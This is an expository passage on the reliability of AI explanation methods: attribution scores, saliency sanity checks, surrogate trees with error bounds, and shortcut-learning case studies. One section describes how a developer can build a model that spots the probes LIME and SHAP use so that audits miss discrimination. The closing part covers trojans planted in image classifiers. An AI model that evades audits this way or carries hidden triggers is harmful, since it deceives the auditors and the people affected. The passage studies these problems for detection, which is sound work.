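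The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, as a black image or a set of training data normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as specified near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the usual reading of the scores is correct.

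Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" in a precise sense. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with brightness or that it falls. Her decision rule has a lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and another over all models for which the second is true. Tossing a coin makes both chances 50%, and always choosing the first hypothesis makes them 100% and 0%. By the theorem, no rule based on the scores can make these two chances add up to more than 100%.

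This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that users are wrong half the time about the models that engineers actually train. SHAP is both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly summarises the result as showing that no method can be both.

To test the attribution scores on trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They moved one input at a time up and down by 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease. They checked whether the scores predicted this. In a second task, they checked whether the scores predicted if the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

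SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near one input, did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, but engineers usually read a heatmap by region. The tabular results are more damaging because people read SHAP scores for features such as income or age one at a time.

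Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model about the specific behaviour of interest. An engineer who wants to know whether more light raises the detector's confidence can brighten the image and run the detector again. To find out whether the output ever changes within some range of inputs, she can test random values from it. If the model has a known Lipschitz constant, a large change can't be confined to a tiny interval, so enough random values will probably reveal it. For ten pixels of a watermark and a Lipschitz constant of 1, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method suits specific questions about a few inputs but can't be used to search a whole image.

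### Scores of zero

People often ignore inputs with scores near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) includes a small example of how feature attribution can mislead. A regression tree with three inputs predicts 1/2 for a particular case. The tree's average prediction is 13/16 when no inputs are fixed. Fixing input 1 at its actual value brings the average to exactly 1/2, and it stays there when the other inputs are fixed too. Fixing inputs 2 and 3 but not input 1 brings the average to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

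Input 1 therefore looks like the most important of the three, but its Shapley score is exactly 0, while input 2 receives −1/16 and input 3 receives −1/4. Input 1 lowers the average from 13/16 to 1/2 when it comes first and raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 when it comes last, and the rises and falls cancel over all the orders.

Marques-Silva argues that methods such as SHAP lack rigour and can mislead people who make decisions with them. He prefers explanations that identify a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. A correctly calculated SHAP score of zero doesn't show that an input has no effect, because the score averages signed contributions, and large ones can cancel. The total index from sensitivity analysis is safer for checking whether an input matters because it averages squared changes, which can't cancel.

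### Models built to deceive

A developer might also want a misleading score. They might be able to produce one by adapting the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which changes an input's score without changing the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to a more practical version of this. Both run the model on artificial inputs, many of which combine values that never occur together, like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. A developer can add a component that detects artificial inputs and applies a harmless rule to them. A lending model might then discriminate by gender among real applicants, while the explanation describes only the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues built models of this general kind to deceive LIME and SHAP.

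Someone can manipulate an attribution by changing the input instead of the model. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which small changes to the input produced arbitrary heatmaps but hardly changed the prediction. An auditor who receives only a developer's attributions therefore can't rule out that the model relies on something forbidden. She needs to access the model and test it on realistic cases that it can't easily distinguish from normal use.

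### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, even without any deception. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' explanations. A correlation of 1 would mean two methods ranked the inputs identically, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated.

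The example at (1, 1, 1) shows that such disagreement needn't involve a mistake. Gradients rank X2 and X3 above X1, one baseline gives all three equal scores, and another makes X1 the only input that matters. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a checklist of what to report with the scores, including the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs. The checklist would show an engineer which disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions, but not which of those questions is relevant to her operating domain.

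Scores can also change when the model is retrained, even if the attribution method stays the same. Caraker and colleagues report that SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They attribute this to correlated inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Equally accurate models can rely mainly on one or the other, depending on the random seed. Their paper is a preprint, and the percentage depends on the threshold for calling a ranking unstable.

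This instability reflects a real difference between two models, so it doesn't make the SHAP scores wrong for the model already in the car.

An explanation can also be fragile when the model stays the same, because the features it selects may stop producing the same prediction once others are revealed. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show a photograph of a loggerhead turtle that a network classifies correctly when it sees only the parts LIME selected. Revealing three more parts changed the network's answer to coral reef.

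### Checking heatmaps against random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether a heatmap depends at all on what the network has learned. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the images. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, this network's heatmaps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

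Gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

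The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had become random. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which leaves traces of the input image in the map. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

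Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise achieves nearly the best possible score on one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used in these checks. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so a noisy method appears highly sensitive to the weights and can outrank a more informative one.

Binder and colleagues also found that randomising part of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, a network whose connections let signals skip layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a correct explanation should change only a little.

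An occlusion test covers parts of the image with blurred patches and measures how well the attribution scores match the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients, although it ranked below them in the randomisation tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation tests also depends on the task. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that the relevant object was known.

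Researchers still use the checks, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary test. The result can depend on which similarity measure is used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which suggests almost no change. But the highest-scoring tenths of the two heatmaps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce.

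*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors, so an engineer can run them on a system like the pedestrian detector. If a heatmap is the same for a random network, she can't use it to find learned faults. If it changes, she knows only that it depends on the weights in some way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends statistically testing interpretability findings in general against randomised networks, and calls this a low bar.

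### Testing what a score suggests

Suppose a heatmap for the pedestrian detector is brightest over the shadow at the pedestrian's feet. The engineer can't conclude that the detector needs the shadow, because the shadow's high score may reflect the baseline or a contribution that other inputs could replace. But she can hypothesize that the detector relies on the shadow, and test this by changing only the shadow.

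She would take a random sample of images of pedestrians with shadows, edit the shadows out, and count how many pedestrians the detector misses before and after. A sharp rise in misses would confirm that the detector relies on shadows and give her a reason to test it on overcast days. For that test she should use real photographs, since editing can leave traces that also affect the detector.

If she draws those photographs at random from the overcast conditions in the operating domain, she can calculate an upper bound on the miss rate there. That bound comes entirely from the count of misses, so it would be the same if a colleague who hadn't seen the heatmap had suggested testing overcast days.

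## If a simple surrogate imitates the model, which guarantees carry over?

An engineer can check a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a network, in full and perhaps even prove it safe. A feature attribution doesn't allow this, because it gives her scores for a model she still can't read. Whether her findings about the surrogate also hold for the network depends on how often the two disagree, and on which inputs.

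### Growing a tree from a network's answers

An ordinary decision tree learns from labelled examples and soon runs short of them, because each split leaves fewer in each branch. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem by training the tree on a neural network's outputs. A network produces an output for any input, including an invented one, so their algorithm, Trepan, can generate as many training examples as it needs.

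Trepan first replaces the label of every training example with the network's output. It then looks for the leaf where another split could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. It estimates this by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. If too few training examples reached a leaf, it generated more that met all the conditions on the path to that leaf and used the network to label them. It stopped at 15 splits to keep the tree readable.

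Trepan draws each feature of an invented example separately, so it can create impossible combinations like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training data and draw new inputs from it, preserving some of the relationships between features. They prove that as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. But even that tree may often disagree with the model. When the model was a controller for driving a simulated car out of a valley, the extracted tree chose the same action on only 81.3% of test inputs.

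A surrogate tree can still expose a fault in the model. Bastani and colleagues extracted one from a random forest that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for those who also had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might already have advised them on reducing their risk. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for people who needed it. The researchers confirmed that the forest showed the same pattern, which was necessary because the tree could have introduced it.

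### Fitting a line near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a surrogate for a single prediction. To explain how a model classified a photograph, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and runs the model on each altered copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear function of a few patches to the model's outputs by weighted least squares.

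The choice of σ can change the explanation. For example, suppose the function is Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3, the point is (1, 1, 1), and switching an input off sets it to 0. There are eight combinations of inputs. If σ is very large, all eight have nearly equal weights and the best fit is X1 + X2 + X3 − 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at all eight. If σ is very small, the fit approaches X1 + 2·X2 + 2·X3 − 2. This is correct at the original point and when only one input is off, but when all three are off it gives −2 instead of 0.

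Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a surrogate that fits the model well near one input may not fit it elsewhere, and that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even near one input. An explanation in terms of image patches can also miss the feature the model uses. If a model classifies photographs as retro because of their sepia tone, greying out patches won't reveal that.

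Like the diabetes tree, LIME has helped find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

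LIME's explanations can be manipulated, and LIME measures the surrogate's agreement with the model only on altered copies of one input. It therefore doesn't show how often the two disagree across the operating domain. An engineer who wants to set a limit on the model's error rate needs a surrogate for the whole domain.

### Error plus disagreement

Suppose the network gives a wrong answer. If the tree gives the same answer, the tree is wrong too. If the tree gives a different answer, the two disagree. Every error of the network therefore falls into at least one of these groups, so

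P(network wrong) ≤ P(tree wrong) + P(network and tree disagree).

All three probabilities must refer to the same distribution of inputs. Suppose the engineer has shown that the tree's error rate is at most 4% and the disagreement rate is at most 3%, each with 97.5% confidence. The network's error rate is then at most 7%, with 95% confidence. The risk that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, even if she calculated both from the same images. She must measure disagreement on inputs that she didn't use to build the tree.

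Craven and Shavlik reported the figures needed to compare this limit with the network's measured error on four tasks. The limits in the table are sums of their estimates, with no margin for sampling error.

| Task | Tree's error | Disagreement | Limit on the network's error | Network's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.2% | 5.9% | 24.1% | 15.5% |
| DNA promoters | 12.4% | 14.3% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
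| Protein-coding DNA | 8.6% | 7.6% | 16.2% | 5.9% |
| Congressional votes | 9.2% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 7.8% |

The limits are loose because the sum counts every disagreement as an error by the network. The voting task is to predict which of two parties a member of Congress belongs to, so exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. The network's error was 1.4 percentage points lower than the tree's, so the network was right in about two thirds of the disagreements.

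The engineer can tighten the limit by finding the correct answers only for the inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree, then adding only the disagreements in which the network was wrong. For the voting task, this reduces the limit from 13.3% to about 10.6%.

In aviation, "surrogate model" often has a different meaning. In its machine learning guidance, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term for a learned model that approximates a slower, more detailed simulation, usually a physics-based one, and describes the learned model as "another step away from reality". Errors add up in a similar way here. If a simulated wing load is always within 2 kilonewtons of the real load, and the learned model is always within 1 kilonewton of the simulation, then the learned model is within 3 kilonewtons of the real load. EASA therefore asks applicants to record the simulation's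 accuracy as well.

### Measuring disagreement without labels

Checking whether two models agree doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A carmaker could run the network and the tree on millions of images from ordinary driving and count the disagreements. But to use the inequality, the engineer also needs the tree's error rate on those images, which requires either labels or a proof.

An engineer who trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network can't reuse the tree's error rate from an earlier test if conditions have changed. Suppose she measured it in daylight and then finds that the two models still disagree on only 3% of cases at dusk. Both may have become less accurate together. The tree learned from the network's outputs, so it also copies the network's mistakes. If the network misses people in wheelchairs, a good imitation misses them too, and the two models agree perfectly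 on those cases.

A high disagreement rate is more informative, because two models that give different answers can't both be right. If they disagree on 10% of dusk images, their error rates on those images add up to at least 10%, so at least one model is wrong on 5% or more of them. To find out which, the engineer can start by labeling the images where the models disagree.

If she has labelled operating data, she will usually get a tighter bound by testing the network directly. To show with 97.5% confidence that the tree's error rate is at most 4%, she needs 91 labelled tests without an error. To show with the same confidence that the tree and the network disagree on at most 3% of inputs, she needs 122 comparisons without a disagreement. Together, these results bound the network's error rate at 7% with 95% confidence. She could get the same bound from 42 error-free tests of the network itself.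 If the network made no errors on the same 91 labelled images, the bound would be 3.2%.

A proof about the tree could replace the labels, but only if someone can write a rule for the right answer. For example, if the correct action is to brake whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, the engineer might prove that the tree follows this rule for every distance and speed in the operating domain. The network's error rate would then be no higher than the rate at which it disagrees with the tree. But she could also use the rule to label her data automatically, and she would have little reason to keep the network.

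The inequality is more useful when a tester can't repeat the labelled tests. Suppose a hospital tests a model on patients whose diagnoses it later confirms, and then has to delete their records. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital can't run it on those patients. But it can compare the two versions on new patients from the same population, without waiting for their diagnoses, and add the disagreement rate to the old version's error bound to get a bound for the new version. The old version is the surrogate here, and it doesn't have to be simple.

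### Why a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network

A few disagreements between the tree and the network change an average only slightly, but even one can invalidate a worst-case guarantee. If the engineer proves that the tree never takes an unsafe action, her proof covers the network only on inputs where the two take the same action.

Suppose the surrogate tree and the model disagree on 0.5% of inputs, and the system makes ten decisions a second. The proof about the tree then doesn't cover 180 of the model's 36,000 decisions each hour. Many of those 180 may be safe, but analyzing the tree can't show that they are. They may also come close together, since a difficult scene can last for many frames.

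More testing reduces this number but cannot prove that the network always matches the tree. To show with 95% confidence that the average is below one uncovered decision an hour, the engineer would need about 108,000 independent comparisons with no disagreements. Even then, an untested input could make the network do something the tree never would. The replacement models that researchers build to study language models leave a similar gap.

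If she ran both models and had the car follow the tree whenever they disagreed, the car would always follow the tree, so she might as well remove the network.

### Deploying the tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) take this approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They start with a neural network that has learned to control something through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). They extract a decision tree from the network, then verify and use the tree.

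Imitating a controller is harder than imitating a classifier, because each action affects which situations come next. If a tree learns only from situations that the network reached, its first mistake may lead to a situation that its training data doesn't cover. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the tree take control. It records the situations that the tree reaches, labels each one with the action the network would have taken, adds them to the training data and trains a new tree.

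Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. It gives each state s, meaning each situation the controller can be in, the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control from state s. Q(s, a) is the total if action a is taken first and the network controls every step after that. The weight is the reward lost by choosing the worst action in s. It is large when a pole is about to fall over and small when the choice of action matters little. In each round, VIPER samples training examples in proportion to these weights and grows a tree from them with a standard algorithm. That tree takes control in the next round. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

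Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem to show why the weights matter. One controller differs from the best one in a single step and earns no reward, because only that step mattered, while another differs in almost every step and earns nearly the maximum. A controller that rarely disagrees with the best one can therefore still perform disastrously, even on average.

They applied VIPER to four tasks:

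| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten time steps |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes don't alter the action, at five states |
| Running robot in simulation | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

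The tree thus matched the network's score in three tasks and scored about 4% lower in the fourth.

In simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box with a paddle at the bottom, and the game ends if the ball reaches the bottom where there is no paddle. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions both follow linear formulas within separate regions, so an automatic solver can check whether any starting position leads to a loss. Bastani and colleagues used the solver to check whether a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each new position, and the tree never loses. The proof assumes that the ball's vertical speed stays within set limits.

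At first, the proof failed. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof does not extend to the original network. The researchers note that the network did not have this fault, but that they cannot tell whether it has others.

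The other guarantees are weaker. The proof for the pole covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Another network and the tree extracted from it also kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable in the engineering sense, which requires the pole to settle back upright. The researchers got a provably stable tree only by extracting it from a conventional controller instead of a network.

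They had no mathematical model of Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they calculated how far the tree's inputs could change before its action changed, which took less than three seconds for each of five states. A tool for verifying neural networks, applied to a network for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

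*MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several controllers that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person can trace the rules behind any single decision a VIPER tree makes, but the deeper trees are too large for anyone to work through unaided. An engineer therefore couldn't check a tree of 9,757 nodes by eye, but this doesn't affect the proofs, because the solver doesn't need a small tree.

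### Readable models from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that engineers should use readable models from the start whenever the stakes are high. She points out that if a surrogate agreed with the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the original on the other 10%, and users can't tell when to trust it. Deploying the readable model removes the disagreement term from the inequality.

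Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For tables of meaningful features, such as age and medical history, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for this purpose.

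Craven and Shavlik's results support Rudin's view that readable models can do the job, though an engineer may first have to train a network to find a good one. On the heart disease data, the network was right for 84.5% of patients, while a tree that a standard algorithm had trained directly on the data was right for only 71.0%. The tree that Trepan extracted from the network was smaller than the standard algorithm's tree and reached 81.8%, so there was a fairly accurate readable model that the standard algorithm had failed to find. Bastani and colleagues similarly think deep networks succeed because they are easier to train, not because they can represent things that trees can't.

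Marques-Silva objects that even decision trees can be hard to interpret correctly, because the path to a decision can include conditions that don't matter. Suppose a car should brake if the radar or the camera detects a pedestrian. A tree might check the radar first and look at the camera only if the radar finds nothing. When only the camera detects someone, the path reads "radar clear, camera detects a pedestrian", even though the camera's detection alone is enough reason to brake. Marques-Silva describes fast algorithms that remove such conditions from a tree's explanations, so the problem calls for care in reading trees but doesn't justify preferring networks.

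The harder problem is that readable models don't work well on images and language. One of SMIRK's images has 360,960 pixels, and no single pixel means anything by itself. If a pedestrian moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change brightness, so a tree that splits on individual pixels would need an enormous number of branches. In language, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A short list of words may be enough to sort posts by topic, but not to translate them.

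Rudin and her colleagues have developed image networks that compare patches of a photograph with patches from the training images and show which ones match. A user can see, for example, that the network matched a bird's beak to another beak. But ordinary network layers still calculate how similar the patches are, and an engineer can't check those layers as she would the branches of a decision tree.

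VIPER has the same limitation. Its tree for Atari Pong takes seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle as input, rather than the screen image. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need such a description anyway. An engineer could similarly build a braking system with a network to find pedestrians and a tree to decide when to brake, or to estimate how uncertain the network is. She might then prove that the tree always brakes in time if the network reports every pedestrian correctly. She would still need a separate bound on how often the network makes mistakes.

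## Do explanations find the faults that later appear in use?

The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" shows that an explanation can expose a fault. An engineer who has to deploy a network because no readable model is adequate also needs to know how often explanations expose faults before the network fails, and what she can conclude if they expose none.

### A source tag on horse photographs

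Researchers often call a model's use of a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a photograph classifier that, like the horse Clever Hans, got answers right by relying on an unintended cue. They compared a deep neural network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, on the public benchmark PASCAL VOC 2007. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks photographs of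 horses above the rest.

The researchers then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the model to the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers edited out the tag, and it labelled a photograph of a sports car as a horse when they added the tag. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags, so in this case the explanation came before anyone suspected a fault.

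These edits show what the classifier relied on in particular photographs. To measure the tag's effect on overall performance, an engineer could score the untagged horse photographs separately, which requires no editing. Removing every tag could make the classifier miss at most the tagged fifth of the horses, because the other photographs would stay the same. False alarms have no such limit if tags start to appear on pictures of other things.

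The deep network had a shortcut too, and the researchers missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. They noticed this only after grouping similar heatmaps automatically, which let them look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

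### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

With chest X-rays, disappointing results at other hospitals came before the explanations. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on others from Indiana. They measured the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

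| X-rays used for testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, so much of the model's 0.931 on that set probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. The Indiana score is no lower than the scores within each training hospital, which suggests that the combined score is the misleading one.

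Zech and colleagues checked this by varying the share of training patients with pneumonia at each hospital while keeping the overall share at 5%. When Mount Sinai and NIH had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the higher score at the training hospitals clearly did not mean the model was better at detecting pneumonia.

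The researchers found this fault without using heatmaps. They made heatmaps afterwards, to explain a separate network that they had trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. That network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because when the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

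### COVID-19 classifiers

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied the kind of network that many groups published early in the pandemic. The training images of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection made up largely of figures from scientific papers, and the images of other patients came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

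The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set. The researchers used explanations only after these tests. Heatmaps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make a healthy patient's X-ray look like a COVID-19 patient's, and it often changed the same markers.

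They then tested the suggestion by swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the positive image by about 280 and multiplied the odds in the negative image by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

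In this case the explanation helped diagnose a failure that the external test had already found. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that an external test isn't enough, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy in the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, but they infer this from which cues transfer rather than measuring performance with all the cues removed.

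A shortcut does not undermine a performance bound as long as the feature it relies on stays linked to the correct label throughout the operating domain. Zech and colleagues describe a case where that link would break. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that detects tubes could do well in tests at many hospitals, then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet been treated. If an explanation highlighted the tube, the engineer would learn that her test patients do not represent these untreated patients.

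### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a model that someone else trained without labels and add a small classifier for their own task. A shortcut in the shared model can affect every task built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts by explaining why a model represents two images as similar, which requires no labels for the final task.

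One of their models, PubMedCLIP, was trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the images from the online collection. On those images, it also raised false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. That is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 61%. The explanations showed that the model treated pairs of X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. This was hardly a blind discovery, since DeGrave and colleagues had already reported annotations in the same collection.

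The explanations contributed more in other cases. The table gives results from the preprint. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last two show the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model and task | Ordinary test | Changed test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | A logo on every image |
| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% | Only images that include people |
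| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% | Only images that include people |
| D2Neighbors, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | Smoother image resizing |
| PatchCore, factory defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | Smoother image resizing |

In the fish photographs, all three models trained without labels responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. D2Neighbors compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. The explanation showed that part of its score came from fine background detail unrelated to defects. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a resizing method that smooths out such detail, a change a factory might make in a software update. The images were better, but the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. When they blurred the model's input so it could no longer use fine detail, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old resizing and 0.93 with the new.

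This case comes closest of all to predicting a failure from an explanation. But the prediction covered only the kind of change that would cause trouble, and the 26% figure came from the test.

None of these studies shows how often explanations miss a fault. Researchers are more likely to publish a heatmap that exposed a source tag than one that exposed nothing, and if a heatmap misses a fault, the fault may go unnoticed until the model fails. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing in advance which models are faulty.

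### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty image classifiers and checked whether attribution methods revealed the faults. The methods could reveal that a classifier relied on the background of a picture, but they could not conclusively identify mislabeled training examples.

In these tests the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether explanations help users who don't. They planted signals in training images, such as a text tag or a slight blur of the background, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for concepts that people can name, and lists of the most influential training examples. All three were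 ineffective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when it was something like blur, which has no particular place in the image for a heatmap to highlight. Heatmaps also suggested that models relied on a signal when they did not.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch, a visual style or an ordinary object. The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the triggers. The methods often failed to highlight the triggers, even though the test was easier than real use, where an engineer would not have such images.

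They also tested methods that generate images that strongly affect the model's output, and so need no example of the trigger. People looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options. With the most helpful method they were right about half the time, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but they knew that there was a trojan and that one of the options was correct. Entrants in a 2024 competition set a new record on the same benchmark, but the organisers still found it hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

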